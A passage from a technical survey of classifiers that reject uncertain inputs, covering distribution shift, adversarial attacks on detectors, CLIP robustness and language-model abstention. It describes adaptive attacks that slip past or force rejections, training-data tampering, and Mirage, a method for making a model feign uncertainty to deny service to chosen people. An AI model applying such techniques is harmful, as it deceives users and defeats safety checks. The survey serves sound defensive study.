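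Checking features one at a time also misses changes in how they relate to each other. Aslansefat and colleagues tested whether their distances could estimate a classifier's accuracy on XOR, an artificial data set in which each class occupies two opposite corners of a square. Each feature alone has the same distribution in both classes. A linear classifier was right on 59% of these points, but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance gave an estimate of 77%, and another distance gave 99%. For four classifiers that did well on these data, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov estimates were within 7 points of the lowest accuracy measured in any test round. These tests involved no shift, so they only show how well the distances track accuracy on familiar data.

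A batch alarm doesn't show which inputs to reject, and it comes after the system has answered many of them. In *Available Guardrails*, a monitor that had checked 2,000 inputs detected a 2.5% change in the correct answers only 11.3% of the time. A distance can also rise because of a harmless change, such as a new camera whose pictures the classifier handles well.

### A guarantee for any test data

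A batch of new inputs can help a classifier decide which inputs to reject, as well as trigger an alarm. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) used this idea to give a guarantee that holds for any shift in the inputs. One of their examples is a lung-scan classifier trained before COVID-19. Scans of the new disease might look normal individually but suspicious as a group.

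In their setting, familiar inputs come from a distribution P and test inputs come from another distribution Q that may be completely different. A single rule from a known class gives the correct label for every input under both. The learner gets n labeled inputs from P and n unlabeled inputs from Q. It then outputs a classifier and a region in which the classifier will answer.

The learner has to limit both the share of inputs from Q that it answers wrongly and the share of inputs from P that it rejects. It can't guarantee a low rejection rate for every Q, because if Q has nothing in common with P, rejecting nearly everything may be the only safe choice. But the rejection rate on Q can exceed the rate on P by at most the total variation distance between P and Q, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

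With probability at least 1 − δ, at most 2ε* of the inputs from Q get a wrong answer and the learner rejects at most ε* of the inputs from P, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class of rules can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, d is 3. With 100,000 inputs of each kind and δ = 0.01, ε* is 5.5%, so at most 10.9% of test inputs get a wrong answer. With a million of each, ε* is 1.9% and at most 3.7% get a wrong answer.

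These numbers fall only in proportion to 1/√n. When P and Q are the same, the error of ordinary learning falls in proportion to 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the slower rate is unavoidable in general when the distributions can differ. The bound is useless for a class of rules as rich as a large neural network, because if d were a million, ε* would stay above 100% until n passed 150 million.

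The error limit is also on residual error, not selective risk. If the learner rejects 95% of the inputs from Q, every answer it gives could be wrong and its residual error would still be 5%.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works in rounds:

1. Train a classifier h that fits all the training examples.
2. Search for another rule that also fits the training examples but disagrees with h on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
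3. Reject every input on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat until no such rule disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the test inputs.

In the earlier example, a machine ran normally up to 60 degrees and failed from 70, with the true cutoff unknown. Suppose h puts the cutoff at 65, ε is 1%, and there are 1,000 test readings. If 300 of them lie between 61 and 64, a rule with its cutoff just above 60 disagrees with h on all 300, so Rejectron rejects that range. If only five lie between 60 and 70, no alternative rule disagrees with h on more than ten readings (1% of the total), so Rejectron answers everywhere. El-Yaniv and Wiener's zero-error strategy would reject the whole gap in both cases.

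The limit on test errors holds because the correct rule is one of the candidates in step 2. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the remaining test inputs, the correct rule would disagree with it on those inputs, and the search would continue. Rejections on familiar data stay rare because Rejectron never rejects a training example and stops after at most 1/ε rounds. Together, these limits make it unlikely to reject regions where familiar inputs are common.

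In a small test on handwritten letters, Goldwasser and colleagues simplified this to a single round, in which a classifier learned to tell training inputs from test inputs. They trained on lowercase letters and then added capitals to the test set. Both the simplified method and SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to reject without seeing any test inputs, rejected mostly capitals. SelectiveNet failed when the test set contained thousands of near-copies of images that a classifier got wrong, because it checks one input at a time and cannot detect repetition. Its reported error rate was 76.8%, which probably covers only the copies, since the other half of the test set was ordinary letters that SelectiveNet almost never got wrong.

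### What the guarantee costs to compute

Step 2 of Rejectron takes a lot of computation. It requires a procedure that finds the rule with the fewest errors on any labeled data set, even when no rule fits the data well. Each round runs this procedure once on an artificial data set that contains every training example n + 1 times, with h's label, and each remaining test input once, with the opposite of h's label. Weights can replace the repetition, but finding the best rule is NP-hard even for very simple classes of rules.

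*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) needs only a weaker procedure, one that finds rules with almost no false positives. Its algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, first splits the inputs by the label h gives them. Within each part, it looks for rules that pick out test inputs but not training inputs, and rejects whatever they pick out. Splitting first can make such rules possible. Suppose the rules are lines through the center of a circle, the training inputs are two opposite points on it, and the test set adds another opposite pair. No such line separates one pair from the other, but after the split each part contains one point from each pair, which a line can separate.

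They also proved that any efficient algorithm for the original problem gives an efficient way to find rules with almost no false positives, so no easier procedure would be enough. This makes even some simple rules hard to handle. Conjunctions, such as "fever and cough and no rash", are easy to learn from familiar data, but learning them with this guarantee would also give an efficient way to learn DNF formulas, which join several conjunctions with "or". *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) still calls learning DNF formulas efficiently a long-standing open problem.

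Assumptions about the familiar data make the task easier. If the familiar data follow a Gaussian distribution, the algorithm in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) learns linear classifiers without restricting the test data. Its running time is the number of features raised to a power that grows with log(1/ε), where ε is the error limit, so it is practical only if there are few features or the limit is loose.

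Other work tried to make the problem easier by letting the learner reject the whole test set, much as a SafeML alarm does. Klivans and colleagues proved that this is no easier than rejecting individual inputs when the familiar data can have any distribution. An algorithm that rejects a batch must have found some difference between test and training inputs. If it used m inputs, at least one of them reflects part of that difference on average, so a single input can be classified as "test" or "training" with accuracy about 1/m above chance. Their method amplifies this margin by splitting the input space into regions. It rejects inputs in regions that contain almost only test inputs and answers in the others.

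The result rules out efficient learning of linear classifiers in this setting, unless standard beliefs about hard learning problems are wrong. Klivans and colleagues showed that efficient learning is possible if the learner can choose inputs and get their correct labels before it receives the test set. This is realistic where a simulator or an expert can label almost any input. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends the original guarantee to systems that learn by imitating an expert and can stop when conditions change.

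### When unfamiliar data can't be detected

Most detectors of unfamiliar data go into use without first seeing a batch of test inputs. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether any algorithm can work under those conditions. The algorithm trains only on labeled familiar data. It must then label familiar inputs correctly and flag inputs from new classes, whatever those inputs look like and however common they are. Detection is learnable if, in every case the algorithm might meet, its error approaches that of the best available rule as the training data grow.

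Rejection of unfamiliar inputs isn't learnable if they can overlap with familiar ones. Suppose some unfamiliar inputs look exactly like familiar ones. If they make up 10% of the data, the best rule accepts all inputs that look like this and is wrong 10% of the time. If they make up 90%, the best rule rejects them all and is also wrong 10% of the time. The training data are identical in both cases, so the algorithm must do the same thing in both, and in one of them it will be wrong 90% of the time.

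Even without overlap, detection can be impossible. Suppose each available rule accepts one interval of numbers, the familiar inputs are 1 and 3, equally often, and the unfamiliar inputs are all 2. No interval accepts 1 and 3 while rejecting 2. The best rule accepts everything from 1 to 3 if unfamiliar inputs are rare, but only one of the familiar values if they are common. An algorithm trained only on familiar inputs can't determine which case applies. Fang and colleagues proved that this happens for every class of rules with a finite VC dimension, under mild conditions. For fully connected networks, they found that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

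*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the earlier paper, proves similar limits for AUROC, a threshold-free measure that doesn't depend on how common the unfamiliar inputs are. Both papers also show that detection can be learnable under some conditions, such as when there are only finitely many possible familiar distributions, or when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

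These limits don't contradict the guarantee of Goldwasser and colleagues, because their learner is given unlabeled test inputs. In the interval example, those inputs would include the 2s, and the learner could detect that it has no labels for them. Goldwasser and colleagues note that without test inputs, their guarantee would be impossible even for intervals.

Test inputs alone don't resolve overlap, though, because if unfamiliar inputs look exactly like familiar ones, a batch of them does too. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that one fixed rule labels everything, so an input that looks familiar also has the familiar label. Their guarantee covers known classes in any new form, but not a new class that looks like an old one or a change in what counts as correct.

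The guarantee's usefulness therefore depends partly on when the inputs arrive. The operator of a network monitor can collect a day's traffic, decide which regions to reject, and then review that day's answers. A car can't wait for thousands of images before it brakes. It could use yesterday's images to decide what to reject today, but the guarantee would then hold only if today's images come from the same distribution as yesterday's.

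## Does rejection work against a deliberate attacker?

The guarantee for arbitrary test inputs also covers inputs chosen by an attacker, but the system must see a batch of inputs before it answers. A system that must decide on each input as it arrives has only its check to rely on. An attacker who knows the check can design inputs to pass it, though each input must also make the classifier wrong. An attacker may also try to get ordinary inputs rejected. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) calls attacks that lower a model's uncertainty overconfidence attacks and those that raise it underconfidence attacks.

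An attack can sometimes get past a confidence check without targeting it. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) altered CIFAR-10 images solely to make an ordinary network misclassify them. The network got 0.22% of them right. When the researchers rejected its least confident predictions, using a threshold that kept 95% of the right answers, accuracy on the rest was 0.18%. On an adversarially trained network, the same check raised accuracy from 53.6% to 57.2%.

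Other detectors look for traces of tampering in the input or in the network's activations. Many seemed reliable against a fixed set of attacks, such as the one-step image changes in the Florence tests, but failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed with the detector in mind. More papers now test against adaptive attacks. *GraphRectify* (2026) includes attacks on classifier and detector together in its final evaluation. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers, reports robust accuracy of only 21% to 23% for its detector alone when the attacker knows both the classifier and the detector. According to *JevAdvBench* (2026), however, researchers usually evaluate confidence-based rejection in decision models on benign inputs.

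A detector can also monitor a user's query history, since some attacks need many similar queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack still beat its detector, but only by adding so much noise that it "defeats the purpose" of such an attack. That much noise defeats the purpose only if someone looks at the input. An attacker who has a copy of the classifier may not need to query the real one.

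### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that spotting an altered input and labeling it correctly are equivalent tasks, up to a factor of two in the attack radius, if computing time is unlimited.

Call a rejecting classifier robust on an input at radius r if it labels the original correctly and, for every change within r, either gives the right label or rejects. Having to answer the original rules out a classifier that rejects everything. From such a classifier, Tramèr builds an ordinary one, which always answers and is robust at r/2:

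1. Run the rejecting classifier on the input z that arrives. If it answers, use its label.
2. If it rejects z, search all inputs within r/2 of z for one that it accepts, and use the label of that one. If there is none, guess.

Suppose the attacker turns an original input x into z by moving it at most r/2. Every point within r/2 of z is within r of x, so any label the rejecting classifier gives it is correct. The search always finds an accepted point, because x itself is within r/2 of z and the rejecting classifier accepts it.

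Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, the receiver can correct only one flipped digit but can detect up to two, because it takes three to turn one code word into the other.

The reverse construction starts from an ordinary classifier that is robust at r/2, and rejects an input z if the classifier labels any point within r/2 of z differently. Suppose the attacker moves x by up to r to get z, and the system accepts z. The point halfway between x and z is within r/2 of both. The classifier labels that point correctly because it is within r/2 of x, and it gives z the same label because z was accepted, so the label of z is also correct.

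This doubles the radius but lowers clean accuracy. The new system answers an unaltered input correctly only if the classifier is right everywhere within r/2 of it, so its clean accuracy equals the old robust accuracy. With the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, the system would correctly answer about 75% of unaltered images instead of 94%, but it would be safe on those images at a radius of 16/255.

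### What detectors were claiming

The theorem lets researchers check claims about detection against the better-tested results for classification. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known one, and none of the papers mentioned this. One paper claimed 75% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 detector at a radius of 2.9 in straight-line distance. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a radius of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%.

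One paper claimed that its detector for handwritten digits worked at a radius of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed to change an image that much can turn one digit into another. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks, while some had tried adaptive attacks that were too weak.

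Certified defenses come with a proof for each input, so their results don't depend on the strength of the attacks in a test. The best certified results closely matched the theorem. A classifier reached 39% at 4/255, and a rejecting classifier reached 37% at 8/255.

The reduction also carries limits over from classifiers to detectors. In the toy distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy at a radius of 0.06. A rejecting classifier that labels 99% of clean inputs correctly is therefore robust on at most 19% of inputs at 0.12. (Tramèr's text halves the radius at this step, but the theorem requires doubling it.)

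He concludes that a rejection option doesn't help robustness, "or at least, not much". This is too pessimistic for a fail-controlled classifier, because his measure treats a rejected original as no better than a wrong answer. In the toy distribution, the rule that answers only when the weak and strong features agree scores 94.9% on this measure, compared with 95% for the strong feature alone, but it makes far fewer errors when there is no attack. The theorem limits how often a system can be both useful and safe, but puts no lower bound on its error rate.

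### What the missing efficiency leaves open

Tramèr's classifier is impractical because nobody has a fast and reliable way to search every input within r/2 when the model is a neural network. So a fast rejecting classifier might exist where no fast ordinary classifier is equally robust.

Tramèr doubts that this explains the published claims. His construction needs no additional training data, and today's robust classifiers seem to be limited more by data than by computing power, since they do far better on attacked training images than on new ones. However, researchers have used cryptography to construct artificial tasks where robust classification is hard because of the computation it requires, and the reduction doesn't show that detection is hard on those tasks.

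The theorem also doesn't cover adversarial patches, such as stickers, which can change a small area of an image by any amount. The proof requires a true distance, and the usual measure of a patch's size isn't one. Experiments with patches have had mixed results. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that adaptive attacks easily bypassed one defense, SAC, while another, PAD, remained relatively robust.

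### Four ways to count a rejection

Papers disagree about whether a rejection under attack is a failure. Suppose a tester attacks 1,000 images:

- On 300, the attacker can get a wrong label accepted.
- On 200, the system rejects the original and every altered version.
- On 100, the system labels the original correctly, but a change of less than a tenth of the radius can force a rejection.
- On 150, it takes a larger change to force a rejection.
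- On 250, the system gives the right label whatever the attacker does.

| Measure | Failures | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: every rejection is an error | 750 of 1,000 | 75% |
| Rejecting the original or a very small change is an error | 600 of 1,000 | 60% |
| Tramèr: only rejecting the original is an error | 500 of 1,000 | 50% |
| Rejected images don't count at all | 300 of 800 | 37.5% |

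The last measure comes from Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*. It resembles selective risk and leaves out an image if the system rejects all its versions. The second measure is a special case of one from Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*. They argue that rejecting a near-copy of a familiar input should be penalized as heavily as rejecting the input, because the classifier could have labeled the near-copy correctly. For larger changes, the classifier may be unable to label the image correctly, so a rejection should be penalized less. The cutoff of a tenth is an example, and they recommend plotting the error for every cutoff from zero to the full radius.

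Rejections can also make an unrelated defense look effective. *Robust Privacy* (2026) tests whether a method stops attackers from extracting private information from a classifier's answers. The tests required the classifier to always return a label, because otherwise an attack might fail "simply because the model refuses to answer".

### Training for doubt under attack

Just outside the attack radius, an adversarially trained network may be as confident in a wrong label as it is in the right one inside. The method of Stutz and colleagues, known as CCAT, teaches the network to become less sure as the change grows:

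1. For half the images in each training batch, find the change δ within the radius ε that gives a wrong label the highest confidence.
2. Compute λ = (1 − |δ|/ε)^10, which is 1 for no change and 0 at the full radius.
3. Train the network to give the right class a probability of λ + (1 − λ)/K and every other class (1 − λ)/K, where K is the number of classes.

With ten classes, the target probability for the right class is 41% at a tenth of the radius and 10.1% at half the radius, close to the 10% that an even spread would give. The hope is that the network's confidence will stay low beyond the radius, so that a threshold also rejects larger changes and other kinds of attack.

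In the CCAT paper's own tests, using a measure the paper defined, CCAT worked well on photographs of house numbers. Its robust error was 39.1%, compared with 56.0% for adversarial training with the same rejection rule. For attacks of twice the radius, the errors were 53.1% and 88.4%. On CIFAR-10, CCAT had a slightly higher robust error than adversarial training at the training radius (68.4% against 62.7%) but was more accurate on clean images.

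CCAT's result depended heavily on how hard it was attacked. For the 39.1% figure, an image counted as broken if any of 84 runs of seven attacks succeeded, and the best single run gave only 23.6%. Chen and colleagues then used a stronger attack on CIFAR-10, which lowered CCAT's robust accuracy by Tramèr's measure from 43.7% to 27.7% at the training radius and from 38.2% to 8.8% at twice that radius.

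Pang and colleagues instead train a second output to predict the true confidence, which is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class (also ConfidNet's target). They multiply the ordinary confidence by a learned factor A between 0 and 1 to get a rectified confidence.

Among predictions with a confidence above 0.5, the true confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. If the label is right, the true confidence equals the confidence, so it is also above 0.5. If the label is wrong, the true confidence is below 0.5, because the correct class can get no more than what remains. The learned version also separates them perfectly if A is within ξ/2 of its ideal value and the confidence exceeds 1/(2 − ξ).

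For example, suppose ξ is 0.1, which requires a confidence above 0.526, and the confidence is 0.6. If the answer is right, the ideal A is 1, so the rectified confidence is at least 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. If the answer is wrong, the correct class has a confidence of at most 0.4, so the ideal A is at most 0.67 and the rectified confidence is at most 0.43.

The theorem only shifts the difficulty to A, because an attacker will look for inputs where A is wrong. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that only about half of the attacked images they examined met the theorem's conditions. At 8/255, using rectified instead of ordinary confidence raised accuracy on the accepted images only from 57.3% to 58.2%. They report that rectified confidence also beat the other scores under adaptive attacks.

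### Searching the neighborhood

Chen and colleagues base a practical check on the reverse construction. For each input, they search within a small radius s for a change that alters the predicted label, and reject the input if they find one. On CIFAR-10 the search takes 10 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass through the network, so it is much slower than a plain prediction.

The table shows their results by Tramèr's measure, which is the share of images on which the system labels the original correctly and no attack makes it accept a wrong label. Training used the smaller radius in each pair.

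| Method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | Digits, 0.3 | Digits, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no rejection | 47.6% | 10.8% | 84.7% | 0% |
| With a confidence threshold | 50.0% | 10.5% | 91.6% | 0% |
| CCAT | 27.7% | 8.8% | 83.2% | 75.5% |
| Rectified confidence | 48.8% | 11.3% | 91.2% | 0% |
| With the neighborhood search | 56.7% | 17.1% | 96.1% | 90.4% |

Rectified confidence did no better than plain confidence at the training radius, but each figure comes from 1,000 images, so differences of about a point may be due to chance. On CIFAR-10, CCAT did worse than adversarial training that used no rejection. On digits, CCAT remained robust to the larger attack, while the other confidence-based methods failed completely.

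The size of the search radius, s, explains much of the last row. With a perfect search, the system accepts a wrong label for an input at distance r from the original only if the classifier gives that same label everywhere within s of the input. The classifier must then already be wrong at distance r − s. On digits, s is 0.1, so an attack at 0.4 is no more dangerous than an attack on the classifier alone at 0.3, the radius used in training. On CIFAR-10, s is only 1.4/255, so an attack at 8/255 is no more dangerous than one on the classifier alone at 6.6/255. The real search is approximate and can miss a label change, so the system has no such guarantee. Chen and colleagues tested their own defense with attacks designed for it, but an independent attempt would be stronger evidence.

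The search also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The system correctly labeled about 80.5% of those in CIFAR-10, compared with 84.8% for the same classifier without rejection. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that no method of choosing which inputs to reject eliminates the trade-off between ordinary performance and robustness.

### An attack that spares the check

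Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, used six existing kinds of adversarial training to build classifiers that could reject CIFAR-10 images, and found that higher robust accuracy doesn't guarantee better rejection. With basic image augmentation, IKL-AT classified 56.2% of attacked images correctly, compared with 51.6% for plain adversarial training. But judging by the published AUGRC values, plain adversarial training's confidence scores were better at separating right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of about 0.98 compared with 0.93 for IKL-AT. For the three methods examined more closely, keeping the risk under attack to 5% reduced coverage to only 18% to 26%.

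Their own method, EV-AT, trains the network to output an amount of evidence for each class. The probability of a class is its evidence plus 1, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all classes, so an image with no evidence for any class gets equal probabilities. Training penalizes any shift in the evidence caused by changing the image within the radius. Averaged over clean and attacked images, accuracy rose from 70.3% for the best existing method to 71.8%, and AUGRC fell from 7.7% to 6.5%.

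These numbers probably make every method in the comparison look better than it is. The main attack, AutoAttack, tries to change the label but ignores the rejection score. Pang and colleagues point out that it also returns the original image whenever it fails, so correct answers keep the high confidence of unaltered images. Rejection based on their rectified confidence raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.6% to 84.3%, but they measured only 58.2% with a different attack.

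The new benchmark shows the same effect. For plain adversarial training, the AUROC implied by the published values is 0.98 under AutoAttack but 0.87 on clean images, so the attack made errors easier to spot. Sournac and colleagues also used a second standard attack, but their main tests did not include an attack aimed at the rejection score, so it is unclear how much of EV-AT's advantage would survive one.

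### When the attacker wants a rejection

An attacker who only wants to stop a system from working doesn't need to cause a wrong label. If a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered speed limit sign, a person may have to take over. Small changes can be enough to cause a rejection, which the usual measures don't show. CCAT rejected only 1.8% of unaltered digit images, but Chen and colleagues could make it reject 99.3% of test images by changing each by at most 0.02. The training method makes such rejections more likely because, with a training radius of 0.3, it lowers the target for the right class to 55% at a change of 0.02.

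When Chen and colleagues counted rejections forced by changes of up to 5% of the radius as errors, CCAT's robust error on CIFAR-10 rose from 72.3% to 100%. The error with the neighborhood search stayed at 43.3%.

The search is vulnerable to larger changes, however. To prevent forced rejections at distance r, the classifier has to be correct at every distance up to r + s, where s is the search radius. A wider search therefore makes it harder for an attacker to get a wrong answer accepted but easier to force a rejection. On digits, the classifier has to be correct up to 0.4, where the adversarially trained one had 0% robust accuracy. If every forced rejection counts as an error, its robust accuracy at 0.3 falls from 84.7% without the check to at most 12.3% with it. On CIFAR-10, where the search radius is smaller, robust accuracy falls only from 47.6% to at most 44.4%.

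An attacker may also be able to act before the system is deployed. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* describes 2023 work by Lorenz and colleagues showing that tampering with training data can make a system reject many inputs and hand them to a fallback, often a person. The thesis itself presents Mirage, a training method that makes a model unsure about a chosen group of inputs while keeping its labels for them correct. A dishonest owner could use it to refuse service to certain people and present the refusals as caution. Counting wrong answers would not reveal this, because the labels are still correct.

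## Do large pretrained models know when not to answer?

Most of the methods so far rely on a training set that separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. A model trained on much of the web has no such clear boundary, because almost any ordinary kind of picture or text may have been in its training data. Users can also give the same model a new classification task by describing it in a prompt, the model's text input. An input can therefore be unfamiliar because it is unlike anything in the training data or because it falls outside the answers that the prompt allows. For example, if the prompt offers only "cat" and "dog", the model should reject a photograph of an airplane, even though it saw many airplanes in training.

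### Image classifiers trained on the web

CLIP, a widely used image-text model, has two networks that turn images and text into comparable lists of numbers. Models of this kind train on hundreds of millions of images paired with text (*Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models*, 2026). To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a description of each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the closest. The designer can therefore choose the classes after training.

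CLIP keeps much more of its accuracy than classifiers trained on ImageNet do when tested on sketches or paintings instead of photographs. Its confidence scores also remained reliable on the shifted images in Heng and Soh's tests.

Some of this robustness arises because the training data already included the test conditions. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) sorted 200 million web images into natural photographs and renditions, such as sketches and paintings. At least 7.9% of the images, about 16 million, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. When they trained CLIP on only natural photographs, 57 million of them, it did noticeably worse on renditions.

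An earlier experiment seemed to show the opposite. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed the training images that most resembled the test images, and CLIP lost little accuracy. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions. Both results make sense if CLIP needs examples of the test images' style but not near-copies of the images. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that even adding a style to the training data doesn't always help with classes that the model hasn't seen in that style.

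*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tests vision models on six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, that were designed to be new even to models trained on web data. Most of the 58 models tested did much worse on these than on older corruptions like blur and noise, which are common on the web. The best models still matched or beat the best of 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds. So web training gives models more than familiarity with the usual tests, but a good score on blur and noise is no longer evidence of how a model will do on unfamiliar inputs.

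### Manipulated images and missing classes

Web training gives little protection against deliberate attacks. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) found that the original CLIP had no robustness to changes of 2/255 or 4/255 per pixel value, although it had the best accuracy on unaltered images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared four CLIP models with the same architecture and found that a larger training set improved robustness only minimally without quality control.

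Defending these models against attack lowers their accuracy on unaltered images, as it does for ordinary classifiers. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026), CLIP's accuracy on unaltered images was 49% to 56% with earlier defenses and 64% to 67% with the paper's own method. The most robust version of that method averaged 57.2% accuracy under attack.

Because image-text models match pictures with words, they also have a weakness that an attacker can try to exploit without any calculation, by writing a misleading word on the picture. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) includes several sets of such pictures in its audit, one of which adds the names of confusing classes to ImageNet photographs.

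A missing class causes the same trouble in CLIP as in an ordinary classifier. Suppose a photograph of an airplane has a similarity of 0.24 to "cat" and 0.20 to "dog". CLIP multiplies similarities by about 100 before the softmax, so "cat" gets a probability of 98%. But with CLIP, the designer can add descriptions of other objects. If "airplane" has a similarity of 0.30, the probability of "cat" drops to 0.25%, and the system can reject the picture because the best-matching description isn't one of the allowed answers. This takes no training images, but it works only if some added description fits the unfamiliar object better than the allowed ones do. The choice of descriptions therefore matters in the same way as the choice of outlier images in outlier exposure.

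### Two ways to read a language model's confidence

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the prompt lists answers A to D, the probability the model assigns to its chosen letter can serve as its confidence. Alternatively, a user can ask the model to state its confidence, for example as a percentage.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the training loss to explain why token probabilities start out well calibrated. Suppose the responses to which a model gives more than some fixed probability are, taken together, less common in the training text than the model predicts. Scaling down their probabilities, and scaling up the others to compensate, would then lower the loss. A model that has finished pretraining shouldn't have such easy improvements left. The argument covers only one threshold, so it doesn't guarantee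 calibration at every level of confidence. But plots for OpenAI's GPT-4, which the paper reprints, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration afterwards.

Poorly calibrated scores can still be useful for rejection if they rank the answers well, but stated confidence often ranks them badly. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), reviewing earlier studies, reports that stated confidence mostly falls between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5, and that the confidences for several candidate answers often add up to more than 100%. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or not. If 90% of the answers share the same score, a threshold can only accept or reject them together. The entropy of the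 token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than stated confidence did.

The gap between stated confidence and token probability can depend on the language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared the two signals for seven models on exam questions in African languages and found a calibration error of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability. In English the errors were about equal. Token probability ranked the answers better in both English and the African languages. Stated confidence did better in other studies, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which signal does better can depend on how they are compared, even when the answers are the same.

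Training can improve both signals. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combines them by having the model start its confidence with "0." and averaging over the ten possible next digits, weighted by their probabilities. If the model assigns a 60% probability to 9 and 40% to 5, the score is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.79, which is more precise than a single digit. With this score, the paper's calibration training raised the AUROC on familiar data from 83.6 to 87.7. On unfamiliar data, it reduced the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and correctness, from 31.2 to 22.8 on a scale of 100.

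### Questions without an answer

A language model can also reject a question in words, by writing "I don't know" or asking for missing details. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether 20 models do this, using more than 35,000 questions from 20 data sets. Some questions rest on a false premise, have no known answer, or leave out something essential. For example, nobody can work out a dog's dose from "5mg/kg" without knowing its weight. The researchers made some of the questions by deleting everything before the final question in math and science problems.

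Another language model labeled each response as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the tested model abstained. The tested models seldom abstained on questions they should have answered.

Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one data set to nearly zero on one of medical questions. Increasing the size of Llama models from 8 to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference. Reasoning models, which learn to write out intermediate steps before answering, did worse than the models they were built from. Two of them abstained 24% less on average. Letting one of them reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512 made it more accurate on answerable problems, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

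The written steps often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem can be solved but fail to act on it. Checking the steps or the internal activations could therefore catch some of these errors, though in AbstentionBench counting doubts in the steps also produced more false alarms. Standing instructions on when to abstain helped both kinds of model. A classification prompt can give similar instructions by listing "cannot tell" among the answers and explaining when to use it.

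The newest models in these tests date from early 2025, and most of the questions are open-ended. The results are better evidence that accuracy and abstention can move in opposite directions than they are of how often a current model abstains.

### Does scoring reward guessing?

Kalai and colleagues blame much of this on how developers score models. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining. Developers use these scores to choose models and training methods, so they end up favoring models that guess.

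They propose subtracting L points for an error and stating this penalty in the question. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L, which is positive when p exceeds L / (1 + L), the threshold given by Chow's rule. A penalty of 3 sets the threshold at 75%.

A later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tests how scoring affects the appeal of a simple check. The model answers each question twice, and the system abstains if the two answers don't match. The table gives results, in percent, on 4,326 short factual questions. The shares of wrong and declined answers were calculated from the published scores.

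| Model | Right / wrong / declined, alone | Right / wrong / declined, with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1 | 61 / 9 / 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7 | 42 / 14 / 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4 | 36 / 15 / 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33 | 34 / 20 / 46 |

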